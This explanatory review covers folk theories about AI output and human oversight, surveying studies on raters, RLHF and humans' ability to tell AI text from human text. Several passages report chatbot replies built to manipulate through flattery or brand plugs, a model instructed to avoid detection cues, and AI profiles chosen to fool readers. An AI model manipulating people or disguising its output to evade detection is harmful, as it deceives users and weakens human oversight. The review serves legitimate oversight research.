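# Folk theories of AI output and their effect on human oversight

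## What is a folk theory of AI output, and where does oversight depend on one?

A folk theory of AI output is an informal belief, picked up from experience or hearsay, about how an AI system works, what it produces or how it fails. For example, someone may believe that a chatbot looks up its answers on the web, or that machine prose can always be recognized by its tone. Many of these beliefs are harmless and some are roughly true. They matter for oversight because the companies that build large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, rely on evaluators, the people who judge the models' output for training, testing or approval. Evaluators who look for mistakes only where they expect them will miss mistakes elsewhere.

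Few studies trace the effect of people's beliefs about AI all the way to the errors they miss. Some record only the beliefs and others count only the errors, so connecting the two usually requires an inference.

### From news feeds to chatbots

Cognitive scientists used the term "folk theory" before social media researchers borrowed it in the 2010s to describe how people explain a feed, the stream of posts that an algorithm selects for each user on a site such as Facebook. The companies disclose little about how the algorithm selects posts. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]*, noted that users often didn't know the algorithm was there. The title quotes a user who had presumably thought a friend's posts were missing from the feed because the two weren't close.

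For *First I "like" it, then I hide it*, researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users while showing them alternative versions of their feeds, and identified ten folk theories of how Facebook selected what they saw. For *What's the Folk Theory?*, French and Hancock (2017) surveyed more than 3,000 people, asking for metaphors for Facebook's feed and Twitter. They then used a further survey to group such metaphors into theories with factor analysis, a statistical method for finding answers that go together.

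*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) defines folk theories as intuitive, informal theories that people develop to explain what a technological system does, and this definition has become common. Suppose a user notices that she mostly sees posts from people whose posts she comments on, and concludes that commenting drives the feed. According to the paper, her theory is good enough if it helps her get what she wants from the site, even if it is wrong. The paper also cites findings from cognitive science that folk theories are often fragmentary and not very consistent, and that one person can hold several at once. This makes them hard to study, because the belief someone states in an interview may not be the one she relies on when she reads an AI's answer.

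DeVito and colleagues describe a mental model, a closely related concept, as a working blueprint of a system, and a folk theory as looser and broader. Chatbot researchers mostly use the term "mental model", though many of the beliefs they collect are loose enough to count as folk theories. Computer security researchers have used the idea too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, cite earlier work by Wash, who sorted home computer users' ideas about threats into eight folk models, four about viruses and four about hackers.

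Experts also hold folk theories. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that "folk" describes the kind of explanation and not the sophistication of the person giving it, so a researcher can hold a technical account and a folk one at the same time. Lin's examples are slogans such as "just autocomplete" and "stochastic parrots". The parrot phrase began as shorthand for a broad critique of how companies build these models, and became a folk theory when people used it without that argument as a complete account of what the models are. Hiring evaluators with technical training therefore may not keep folk theories out of oversight.

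### What people think a chatbot is doing

For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023 and asked how the system produces a reply. Eight described a super searcher, which breaks a question into keywords, looks them up on the internet or in a database and combines the results. Six, all with technical backgrounds, described a text predictor that generates each word from the words before it. Four others saw the process as more or less magic.

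The search picture seems common well beyond that small group. In a survey described in *How do people think AI works?* (2026), 45% of respondents thought an AI looks up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it follows a script, and only 28% thought it guesses which words should come next.

How wrong a folk theory is depends on the product. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026) watched 20 university students use Microsoft's Copilot assistant in a web browser. That version ran on GPT-4, a model now several generations old. The students most often saw Copilot as a search engine that summarises its results. This was nearly right, because Copilot runs a web search and passes the results to the model. The same belief would be badly wrong about a chatbot that answers from its training alone.

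The students also carried over their habits from search. They watched for paid placement among the links but were much less wary of the citations, and they usually accepted a factual claim because it had a citation, without opening it. One student, asking about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme, assumed that a linked page from a health-service trust was reliable. When the interviewer asked what the page was about, it turned out to describe a method, with "thyme" in its name, for talking with people in distress. The student still thought the answer was right because it sounded logical. Seymour and colleagues give a believable account of beliefs directing attention, but it comes from interviews. They didn't count the errors the students missed or include a comparison group with different beliefs.

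Some people credit the model with motives. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one neutral and one manipulative. The manipulative replies used tactics such as excessive flattery or an unrequested plug for a brand. Some participants thought the system was using flattery to persuade them. Others insisted that it was only predicting text, and a middle group said it had no inner life but still described its replies in terms of care or disappointment. Shi and colleagues suspect that both extremes leave people vulnerable to manipulation, because those who see a persuader may trust it as they would a human one, and those who see only a text predictor may overlook manipulation in the wording. They did not measure vigilance, so this is a conjecture.

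In focus groups, Li, Kim and Lou (2026, *Into the black box*) found that participants formed their ideas about AI by interpreting terms like "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own use of chatbots and comparing AI to familiar objects. The Copilot students had learned their ways of phrasing requests mainly by trial and error, with some help from friends and social media, and none mentioned guidance from the companies.

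### Beliefs about style and beliefs about failure

The beliefs above are all about how AI produces its output. Oversight depends more directly on what people infer from those beliefs, and it helps to separate inferences about style from inferences about failure.

A belief about style concerns what AI text looks like. Lin discusses the belief that LLM output must be bland because it is "the average of the internet", and instead attributes the blandness to product choices: cautious settings for picking the next word, training that favours generic phrasing, and uniform instructions that companies attach to conversations. If Lin is right, a product update can make a belief about style outdated. Readers use such beliefs for attribution, which is judging whether a human or an AI wrote a text. Calling a human-written text AI-written is a false AI attribution. Who a reader believes wrote a text can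 also change how they rate it, and this change is called attribution bias.

Some beliefs about AI concern how it fails. The Association for Psychological Science, which publishes psychology journals, warns authors that LLMs can generate content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin objects that the wording implies a system trained on language is unreliable by nature, and leaves out whether it can consult sources or check its work. The warning still has merit because it describes a fluent error, which is a mistake of fact or reasoning in an answer that reads smoothly and sounds confident.

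People can also disagree about what a failure is. According to a summary in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro found that people with a computer-science background or long experience of LLMs saw a nonsensical answer as an error and carried on, while novices saw it as the model acting on its own and found it uncanny. Another belief about failure is human projection, the assumption that the same things are hard, easy or reasonable for an AI as for people. Someone who assumes this may not check a model's arithmetic after watching it solve a difficult problem.

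People confuse style with failure when they expect a wrong answer to look wrong. It may or may not, and psychologists have a way to measure this.

### Cues, and four ways a verdict can turn out

A cue is a feature of a text, such as a word, a punctuation mark or a tone, that a reader takes as a sign of its source or quality. The standard framework for studying cues is the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, which Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, explain with weather forecasting. Nobody can observe tomorrow's weather, so a forecaster goes by what she can observe, such as today's temperature. Cue validity is how strongly the cue is in fact linked to the thing she wants to know. Cue use is how strongly the cue moves her judgment. (Brunswik's own terms were "ecological validity" and "cue utilization".)

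Researchers often measure both as correlations, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. In a 1955 study, ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots. The median correlation between a clinician's estimates and the patients' IQ test scores was a moderate 0.47. A researcher can also correlate each feature with the test scores and with the estimates to see whether the inkblot responses were poor evidence or the clinicians relied on the wrong features. However, cues tend to occur together. An answer that reads smoothly will often also sound confident, which makes it hard to tell which of the two swayed a reader.

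When an evaluator accepts or rejects an answer, the verdict can be correct in two ways: accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. Judging a wrong answer to be correct is a false acceptance. Judging a correct answer to be wrong is a false rejection. (The phrase "false positive" is best avoided here, since some evaluation studies use it for false acceptance and detection studies use it for false AI attribution.)

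In an invented example, a rater, meaning an evaluator who scores or compares answers, receives 100 answers, of which 20 are wrong. Five of the wrong answers are awkwardly worded and 15 are fluent. Ten of the 80 right answers are also awkward. The rater believes that AI mistakes show in the wording, so she checks only the awkward answers, and her checks are always correct. For comparison, a second rater rejects all awkward answers without checking them, and a third accepts every answer.

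| Invented rater | Right answers accepted | False acceptances | Wrong answers rejected | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only awkward answers | 80 | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| Rejects awkward answers on sight | 70 | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The rater who checks only awkward answers misses 15 of the 20 errors. Her belief still has some basis. A third of the awkward answers are wrong (5 of 15), compared with about 18% of the fluent ones (15 of 85), and checking 15 answers at random would have found three errors on average instead of five. The cue has some validity, with a correlation of about 0.14 between awkwardness and error, but she misses most of the errors because there are far more fluent answers than awkward ones. The rater who rejects on sight bases every verdict on this weak cue alone, a cue use of 1, and gets 75 verdicts right, compared with 80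 for accepting every answer.

### Rating, RLHF and red-teaming

Oversight depends on this kind of judgment in several places. In plain rating, people score answers one by one or pick the better of two, and developers use the results to compare models or decide whether one is ready for release. When raters accept bad answers, the system looks better than it is.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People compare answers, developers turn their preferences into a reward signal, and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to increase that reward. Lin stresses that the result can't be detached like a filter, because the adjustments go into the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills. A rater's mistakes therefore affect the model itself. If verdicts like those of the rater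 who rejects on sight became training data, training would reward 15 fluent but wrong answers and fail to reward ten correct but clumsy ones.

Red-teaming is the deliberate search for a system's failures, before or after release. A red-teamer decides what to try rather than judging answers she is given, so her beliefs about how the system fails can shape the search before there is any output. A weakness she never thinks to probe won't appear in her results.

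### The causal chain and its rivals

In all of these tasks, the worry is that an evaluator's belief about AI output leads her to attend to some parts of the output and skim others, and that what she attends to determines her judgment. The invented rater fits this causal chain by design. It is harder to tell whether a real evaluator fits it, because a rater with no beliefs about AI could miss the same 15 fluent errors.

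She might be short of time. If she can make only 15 checks, it is sensible to start with the awkward answers, and the deadline explains why she misses errors in the others. One student in the Copilot study said she didn't want to spend more time on the citations if the answer gave her what she needed.

Or she might lack the knowledge to recognise the error, however closely she reads. Some participants in Shi and colleagues' study had trouble telling whether a reply was manipulative when they didn't know the topic, such as US election procedures. Participants who knew the topic showed no consistent advantage, but the researchers had not measured expertise systematically, so it remains unclear whether knowing the topic helps.

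Ease of reading is probably the rival explanation that is hardest to separate from the chain. A smooth text may feel true whoever wrote it, so a reader could be taken in without any theory of AI. The thyme answer sounded logical to the student who read it, but it might have sounded just as logical in a cookbook.

These explanations lead to different predictions. If raters miss errors in fluent text because they lack time, they should catch many more without a deadline. If they lack knowledge, a reference answer should help. Telling raters that a human wrote the text should weaken the effect of beliefs about AI but leave the effect of smooth prose roughly unchanged. To test the chain directly, researchers would change the raters' belief while keeping the time, the knowledge and the text the same.

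A belief about AI output also does not always affect what people pay attention to. The students Seymour and colleagues interviewed knew that chatbots make things up, and commonly said that anything with real consequences needed checking, but most of the time they did not open the citations.

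## How well can people tell AI text from human text?

Asking readers whether a person or an AI wrote a text is a convenient way to test beliefs about style, because the researcher knows the answer and can count how often readers get it right. In most experiments, readers do little better than chance. A few people do much better, but it is still unclear how common they are.

### Most readers score close to chance

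*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI-generated text, images or voices from human ones. Accuracy ranged from 28% for 20 language instructors judging translations to 100% for two poetry critics, but most results were near 50%, which is the accuracy expected from guessing when half the items are AI-generated. Ramos did not compute a pooled average because the studies differed too much. Seventeen studies concluded that people could not reliably beat chance, six concluded that they could, and seven took no clear position.

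Voices were the easiest to judge and text the hardest. Ramos calculated a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values compatible with the data, for each of 34 accuracy figures. The entire interval was above 50% for all three voice results, three of the seven image results and only two of the 24 text results. One of those two came from Szabó and colleagues, whose 576 Hungarian readers identified the author of a story 66% of the time. The other came from an experiment on conversations by Kober and colleagues, in which participants who knew beforehand that their partner might be an AI were right 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who weren't warned. Some failures may therefore happen because people don't consider that they might be dealing with an AI.

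The review probably makes readers look a little worse at telling AI text from human text than they are. Ramos used the number of readers as the sample size, regardless of how many texts each reader judged, which produces very wide intervals for small panels. For example, two raters in Goodman and colleagues' study identified AI-written personal statements with 97% and 99% accuracy, but their result still doesn't count as clearly above chance. The search also covered only one database, Scopus, and Ramos screened only the first 1,200 of its 22,541 results.

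Larger studies of text still find low average accuracy. In *TURING* (Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues, 2026), 214 people judged 500 texts, half of them written by humans, across ten genres and got about 59% right. Two automatic detectors got 88% right on the same texts. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) found no sign that its 1,054 participants could tell machine-written news from human-written news. That result is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because about 98% of the texts were machine-written, so the comparison rests on very few human ones.

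### Nine readers and 300 articles

The best-known evidence on the other side comes from Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*. They hired nine freelancers to read English nonfiction articles. Each of the five experiments used 30 human-written articles from American newspapers and magazines and 30 AI-written counterparts. The researchers had a model write each counterpart from the human article's title, subtitle, publication and approximate length. The freelancers didn't see the titles and didn't know that the articles came in pairs. They labelled each article as human or AI, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph.

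The first experiment used GPT-4o, then a widely used OpenAI model. Four of the freelancers either didn't use LLMs or used them only for tasks other than writing. These non-experts caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. The other five, who often used LLMs for work such as editing and copywriting, caught 92.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones.

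The paper gives the non-experts' rate of these false AI attributions as both 51.7% and 52.5%, and the experts' as both 3.3% and 4.0%. Each discrepancy is a single judgement, out of 120 for the non-experts and 150 for the experts. The experts' individual results average 3.3%, so that figure is correct. The paper has no such breakdown for the non-experts, but it makes almost no difference which of their figures is used.

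Only the experts took part in the other four experiments, which used text from a different company's model, paraphrased text and text from o1-pro, a reasoning model that OpenAI released during the study. For the last experiment, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they relied on, compiled the lists into a guidebook and instructed o1-pro to avoid everything in it. The table shows the average of the five experts' individual results and the result of their majority vote, the label that at least three of them chose.

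| AI articles written by | AI articles an expert caught | Human articles an expert flagged | Errors by majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 3.3% | 0 of 60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 10.0% | 0 of 60 |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 94.7% | 4.0% | 0 of 60 |
| o1-pro | 79.3% | 3.3% | 1 of 60 |
| o1-pro with the guidebook | 74.0% | 7.3% | 0 of 60 |

The vote was wrong on one of the 300 articles, a piece o1-pro wrote about the search for a hidden planet. Of the automatic detectors Russell and colleagues tried, only Pangram, a commercial product, did about as well.

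Annotator 3 accounts for almost all of the drop in the last two rows. This annotator caught 84 of the 90 AI articles in the first three experiments, but only five of the 30 by o1-pro and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote with the guidebook. The other four experts still caught more than 90% in both. Annotator 3 had started to treat contractions, slang and words like "just" and "actually" as signs of a human writer. The rule was reasonable for earlier models, which rarely wrote that way unless asked to, but o1-pro used contractions and colloquialisms freely. Annotators received no feedback during the study, so Annotator 3 could not find out that the rule had stopped working.

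### The reasons readers gave

The written explanations show how the two groups' folk theories differed. Non-experts tended to take any fancy or rare word as a sign of AI, while experts looked for the particular words that models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial". Non-experts expected humans to have better grammar than models, while experts knew that people make more mistakes. Non-experts also took a neutral tone as a sign of AI. Many newspaper articles are neutral on purpose, so this rule led them to wrongly attribute many human-written texts to AI.

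Russell and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the experts' 1,500 explanations by the kinds of clues they contained. The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of them, sentence structure in 35.9%, and grammar or punctuation in 24.8%. When experts wrongly flagged a human article as AI-generated, it was often because it contained a word like "delve".

The experts noticed different things. Only one picked up on names, although an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63.3% of the GPT-4o articles. Another concentrated on whether the quotations sounded natural. This variety helps explain why the vote succeeded. On average, an expert judged about 91% of the 300 articles correctly. If five such readers make their mistakes independently, the majority will be wrong about 0.7% of the time, or on two articles in 300. Voting helps much less when readers are nearly guessing. If five independent readers are each right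 52.5% of the time, as the non-experts were, their majority vote will be right only about 55% of the time.

Like beliefs stated in an interview, these explanations may not match what the readers actually relied on, so they don't measure cue use.

The experts mentioned factual accuracy in only 7.2% of their explanations, and Russell and colleagues didn't examine it further. This gap is important for oversight because a reader can be excellent at telling AI text from human text without considering whether the text is true. The experts' scores therefore don't show that they would catch a factual error in fluent text.

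### Confidence is a poor guide

The non-experts in the first experiment rated their confidence at 4.03 out of 5 on average, although their accuracy was close to chance. The experts, who were nearly always right, averaged 4.39. Someone who saw only these ratings would have thought the two groups were about equally accurate.

People can even be less accurate when they are more confident. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words, one by a human and one by GPT-4o, and asked which was the human one. Some participants saw the right answer after each pair, and the rest saw the answers only at the end. The second group was right 55.4% of the time, but did worse than chance on the answers they were most sure of. With other factors held constant, each extra point on the seven-point confidence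 scale lowered the odds of a correct answer by about 13%. A few participants were wrong so consistently that they were probably following a backwards rule.

Participants who received feedback reached 65.1% accuracy, and their confident answers were no longer less accurate than their other answers. Their average confidence was almost the same as the other group's, so the feedback seems to have changed when they felt sure without changing how sure they felt overall.

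Newer models may make readers more confident without making them more accurate. In an experiment by Zaitsu, Jin and colleagues (*Stylometry can reveal artificial intelligence authorship, but humans struggle*, 2025), 403 Japanese participants mistook a text by OpenAI's o1 for human writing more often than one by the older GPT-4o, and were more confident when judging it. However, participants saw only one text from each model, so the difference may come from those two texts rather than the models.

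### How often a flag is right

Half of the articles in each of the Russell experiments were AI-written. When an expert in the first experiment flagged an article as AI, the flag was right about 97% of the time. AI text is rarer in many real settings, where the same reader's flags are less reliable because there are more human texts to flag by mistake.

Suppose that 10% of texts are AI-written. The chance that a flag is right is the share of all texts that are AI-written and flagged, divided by the share of all texts that are flagged. For a single expert in the first experiment this is

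(0.10 × 0.927) / (0.10 × 0.927 + 0.90 × 0.033) ≈ 0.76.

The table does the same calculation for 1,000 texts. Its last row uses the experts' average over the four later experiments.

| Reader | AI texts flagged, out of 100 | Human texts flagged, out of 900 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-expert | 57 | 465 | 11% |
| Single expert, first experiment | 93 | 30 | 76% |
| Single expert, later experiments | 86 | 56 | 61% |

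A non-expert's flag is practically worthless here. Flagging texts at random would be right 10% of the time. Going by the later experiments, even an expert working alone would be wrong in about two of every five accusations, far too often for a teacher deciding whether to charge a student with cheating.

The majority vote is safer, but it's hard to say by how much. It flagged none of the 150 human articles, though its true error rate on human articles could still be as high as about 2%. At that rate, about 85% of the articles it flagged would be AI-generated.

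Software now does better than that. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, given only the text and a simple prompt, caught 97% of fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human ones. Pangram's current version also caught 97% and flagged none of the human texts. If 10% of texts were AI-written, a flag from either would almost always be right. Gemini flagged more of the latest news articles, about 0.5% of those that Pangram classified as human, though some of these may have been AI-written. At that rate, and with the same 10% share, about 96% of its flags would be right. In early 2025, the best human readers did better than nearly every detector that Russell and colleagues tested, including prompted GPT-4o and o1. Desai and colleagues did not test people, so there is no direct comparison with today's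 models.

All of these figures are for texts classed as either human or AI. People often edit AI drafts or have AI polish their own, and readers seem to be bad at recognising such mixtures. In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans*, raters who could also answer that a text was a mixture were right 19% of the time across five levels of AI involvement, and 10% of the time for text that AI had written from scratch.

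### How far the expert result reaches

The Russell paper doesn't show that frequent ChatGPT users in general can spot AI text, though its title could suggest this, because the researchers selected their experts for accuracy. Of the five freelancers they started with, one did very well. They then recruited ten more people with similar backgrounds, all of whom often used LLMs and had worked in editing or writing, and tested them on five articles that most of the original group had got wrong. Five people passed, and four of them joined the panel after each correctly judging at least 54 of the 60 articles in the first experiment.

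So even among people with the right experience, six of ten didn't qualify. The 92.7% figure is also somewhat inflated, because it comes from the test the experts had to pass to be included. But their skill was real, since luck is very unlikely to explain 54 correct answers out of 60, and they caught about 94% of the AI articles in the next two experiments. The study shows that some readers can identify AI text well, but five people are too few to show how many others could.

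The material was also narrow, since the human articles were professionally edited American journalism of under about 1,000 words. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested a wider range of texts, with 19 annotators who worked on language technology and judged texts in their native languages. Their accuracy averaged 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages. Most of them saw a human text and an AI text side by side and had to pick the human one, which is usually easier than judging a text alone. Accuracy was 99.8% for English peer reviews, but only 50.7% for Vietnamese Wikipedia articles and 50.1% for single Arabic tweets. A tweet gives even an expert very little evidence, and Wang and colleagues suspect that models imitate Wikipedia well because their training data contains so much of it.

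The Russell results also may not hold for newer models. No published study appears to have repeated the experiments with experts and a model from 2026. The closest is *Confidence without consensus?* (Hack, Resnik and colleagues, 2026), in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each wrote a new abstract for each of 15 published urology papers. Eight urologists then judged whether a human or AI had written each of the 60 abstracts, including the originals. They recognised 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy. They called Claude's abstracts human 60% of the time, almost as often as the originals. They agreed with one another no more than would be expected by chance.

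This is discouraging, but it doesn't show that the experts' skill is out of date. Hack and colleagues chose their readers for their knowledge of urology, without screening them for skill at recognising AI text. A structured abstract of about 250 words also leaves much less room for style than a magazine article. The human abstracts dated from 2025 or 2026, so some of their authors may have used AI.

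### Why both results can hold

If good readers exist but are rare, average accuracy should be near chance. Suppose that one reader in 20 is as good as an average Russell expert, at 91%, and the rest are like the non-experts, at 52.5%. The group would average about 54%, which most studies would report as close to chance. Even a panel of five experts at 91% would not count as clearly above chance under the review's method, because the interval that Ramos used would reach down to 47%.

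The two kinds of study also tend to use different kinds of expert. Many of the professionals in the review were surgeons, lecturers or admissions staff who knew the subject or the genre, while the experts in the Russell study knew what AI prose looks like. Knowing the subject did not help the urologists, but it may sometimes help. In *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, readers recognised 154 of 160 human answers and 112 of 160 chatbot answers.

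In lens model terms, many texts contain valid cues to whether a person or an AI wrote them, but most untrained readers rely on other cues or give the valid ones the wrong weight. Zaitsu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on features such as function words and phrase patterns, and it separated human from AI texts with 99.8% accuracy. Their participants struggled with texts from the same collection.

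It is less clear how some people learn the right cues. Using AI a lot doesn't seem to be enough. One of the four Russell non-experts used chatbots every day, for purposes other than writing, and Milička and colleagues found no link between how often participants used AI and how well they did. People may learn the cues by seeing many texts while knowing who wrote them. An editor who works on ChatGPT drafts all week gets that kind of practice, and the Czech participants with feedback got a short version of it. Their accuracy rose over 17 pairs, without anyone telling them what to look for.

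## Which cues do readers use, and which ones mislead them?

Readers who score close to chance may be guessing, or they may be relying on cues that don't work. Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2023) tried to distinguish these explanations in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*. In six experiments, 4,600 people read short self-descriptions of the kind that Airbnb hosts, online daters and freelancers post, and judged whether AI had written them. In the three main experiments, real people had written half of the profiles, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 had generated the rest. The researchers had trained these OpenAI models, which predate ChatGPT, further on real profiles.

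Participants correctly judged whether a person or an AI had written a text 50 to 52% of the time, depending on the experiment. However, they agreed with one another slightly more than they would have by guessing at random (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.07, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Since their judgments were almost unrelated to who had written the texts, this agreement must have come mostly from shared but mistaken beliefs about AI text.

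### Cue use and cue validity in online profiles

When asked to explain a verdict, participants mentioned content (such as family or life experiences) in 40% of their answers, grammar in 28% and tone in 24%. Some people took grammatical mistakes as a sign of a poor AI, and others as a sign of a fallible human.

People often can't explain their decisions, so Jakesch and colleagues also measured the cues directly. They computed features such as word length from the texts, and had another 1,300 people mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They then fitted two statistical models to the same 15 features, one to predict whether participants would suspect AI (cue use) and one to predict whether AI had written the profile (cue validity).

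Some results in the table are odds ratios. A ratio above 1 means the feature raised the odds of AI, and a ratio below 1 means it lowered them.

| Feature of the profile | Readers' suspicion of AI (cue use) | Real link to AI (cue validity) | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense | 1.11 | 1.23 | Helped |
| Repetition | 1.08 | 1.47 | Helped |
| Grammatical errors | 1.05 | 0.85 | Misled |
| Long words | 1.03 | 0.78 | Misled |
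| Rare word pairs | 1.04 | 0.67 | Misled |
| Contractions | 0.95 | 1.13 | Misled |
| First-person pronouns | 0.93 | 0.99 (no clear link) | No use |
| Family words | 0.91 | 1.01 (no clear link) | No use |

Repetition was the best sign of AI in these profiles, but it affected readers slightly less than words about family, which didn't help to tell AI profiles from human ones. Readers also interpreted several cues backwards, suspecting AI when they saw long words or unusual word pairs, which were more common in human profiles.

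Contractions also misled readers, as they later misled one of the experts in Russell and colleagues' study. The models in the profile experiments had extra training on casual writing, which may be why they used contractions so often. A chatbot without that training might have written profiles with different cues, so the validity figures don't apply to AI text in general.

Readers would have identified AI-written profiles more accurately by relying only on nonsense and repetition than by using all the cues they did. Jakesch and colleagues tested a rule that classified a profile as AI-written if at least a third of the people who had labelled it found it nonsensical or repetitive. The rule was right 58.8% of the time, compared with 51.7% for the participants.

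The paper concludes that participants could have reached 58.8% accuracy by using only those cues, but this is probably too optimistic for a single reader, because the rule combines the impressions of two or three people. Individual labellers found 13.6% of AI profiles nonsensical and 12.7% repetitive, compared with 9.6% and 7.1% of human ones. If nobody gave the same profile both labels, one person would flag 26.3% of AI profiles and 16.7% of human ones, for an accuracy of about 55%. The valid cues were useful, but a reader who relied only on them would still have made many mistakes.

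### Why payment and feedback didn't help

In the dating experiment, the researchers offered half of the participants a $3 bonus, about twice their basic pay, for getting at least nine of 12 profiles right. Those participants were right 51.6% of the time, compared with 51.4% for the others. This makes sense if the problem was mistaken beliefs, because looking more carefully for grammatical errors doesn't help someone who wrongly thinks they point to AI.

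Feedback can show people that a belief is wrong, but it did little to improve accuracy in the experiment with freelancers' profiles. The half of participants who learned after each verdict whether it was correct scored 51.2%, compared with 50.3% for those who got no feedback.

One likely reason is that they saw too few examples. Labellers found about 12% of profiles nonsensical, so a participant who read 12 profiles would have seen one or two, hardly enough to learn that nonsense is a useful cue, especially since human profiles sometimes seemed nonsensical too. Feedback did help the Czech readers in Milička and colleagues' experiment, but they saw a human passage and an AI passage side by side each time, which makes the differences easier to notice.

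### Text chosen to fit readers' beliefs

If readers share mistaken beliefs, someone who knows those beliefs should be able to exploit them. Jakesch and colleagues tested this in three further experiments. They generated many new AI profiles, used models of the earlier participants' verdicts to predict which ones would seem human, and drew a sample from the top fifth. New participants called these profiles human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.6% for ordinary AI profiles and 51.7% for real people's profiles.

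The selected profiles seemed more human than profiles written by people. The researchers didn't need a better language model for this, since they only chose among outputs from the models they already had. A mention of family can make a profile seem more human even if the system that wrote it is no more capable.

The shared beliefs still predicted individual readers' verdicts poorly. A model based on the features in the table and a few others predicted verdicts on new profiles with 57.6% accuracy. Participants had called 53.8% of profiles human, so always predicting "human" would have been right almost as often. Selection worked anyway because it picked the profiles that best fitted the beliefs, and a slight tendency in each reader adds up over hundreds of verdicts.

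The selection methods also differed. Only the dating experiment relied entirely on the measured features. For the Airbnb profiles, the researchers used a language model trained to predict readers' verdicts, and it may have picked up unidentified cues.

### Em dashes, swearing and good prose

The profile experiments took place before most people had used a chatbot. Readers have since heard a great deal about how AI writes, but this doesn't seem to have made them much better at recognising its writing. In *AI translation of literary texts is 'fine'*, Ferstler, Podoxin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 keen readers of fiction to compare two English translations of the opening of a recent French, Polish or Japanese novel: the published human translation and one from a system that used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to translate, review and revise the text.

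Each reader did this for two novels, reading about 8,000 words of each translation. They identified the AI translation in 17 of 30 comparisons, which is no better than chance. They were also wrong in eight of the 20 cases where they felt very or extremely confident.

Ferstler and colleagues sorted readers' reasons for their guesses and used the term "folk theories" only for stock ideas about AI writing, such as that em dashes are "a classic sign of AI" or that AI avoids swearing. A reader could give several reasons for one guess.

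| Reason for the guess | Right guesses (of 17) | Wrong guesses (of 13) | Right when readers gave this reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor sentence flow or grammar | 7 | 4 | 7 of 11 |
| Too literal a translation | 6 | 3 | 6 of 9 |
| Word choice | 8 | 9 | 8 of 17 |
| Folk theories | 5 | 5 | 5 of 10 |
| Voice and emotional tone | 2 | 5 | 2 of 7 |

Readers who cited a folk theory were right half the time. Concrete faults in the text seem to have been better evidence, and formatting problems, such as confusing scene or paragraph breaks, were the best. But 30 guesses are too few to rank the reasons in the table with confidence. The belief that AI prose is flat or mechanical is also a folk theory in the wider sense, though Ferstler and colleagues counted it under voice and tone. It led several readers to mistake the human translation for the machine's.

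Readers' preferences best predicted their guesses about which translation was human. In 28 of 30 comparisons, readers thought a person had written the version they preferred. This included all 11 who preferred the AI translation and 17 of the 19 who preferred the human one.

Every right answer came from a reader who picked her favourite version as the human one. If readers had always done this, they would have been right 19 times. Two readers each went against their preference once, and both were wrong. One was misled by em dashes, and the other noticed French sentence structure in a translation from French and decided that the machine must have produced it.

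Readers may use quality as a cue and assume that the worse text is the AI's. It is also possible that suspecting AI made them like a text less, because they had guessed the source of each translation separately before comparing the two. If readers do use quality as a cue, oversight could suffer, since an evaluator who expects AI text to be visibly worse may check it less carefully when it reads well.

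### When every writer has a chatbot

In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 21 people wrote opinion pieces about remote work and could use a Claude chatbot. Twelve of them saw a warning that an AI detection tool would analyse their work. Then 251 judges compared pairs of texts, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and chose the one "written by a human". The judges did not know that both writers had a chatbot.

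Most writers had pasted in the chatbot's replies almost unchanged. On a scale where 1 means an exact copy, the median was 0.978 for unwarned writers and 0.953 for warned ones. The judges still had to choose between a warned and an unwarned writer's text, and they picked the warned writer's in 54.13% of 1,999 comparisons.

Tabach found no clear difference between the two groups of texts in vocabulary, sentence length, pronouns or contractions, and concluded that the judges noticed something these measures miss. That is possible, but the study had only 41 texts, and a few contained little or no chatbot writing. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges called that writer's two texts human 72% and 76% of the time.

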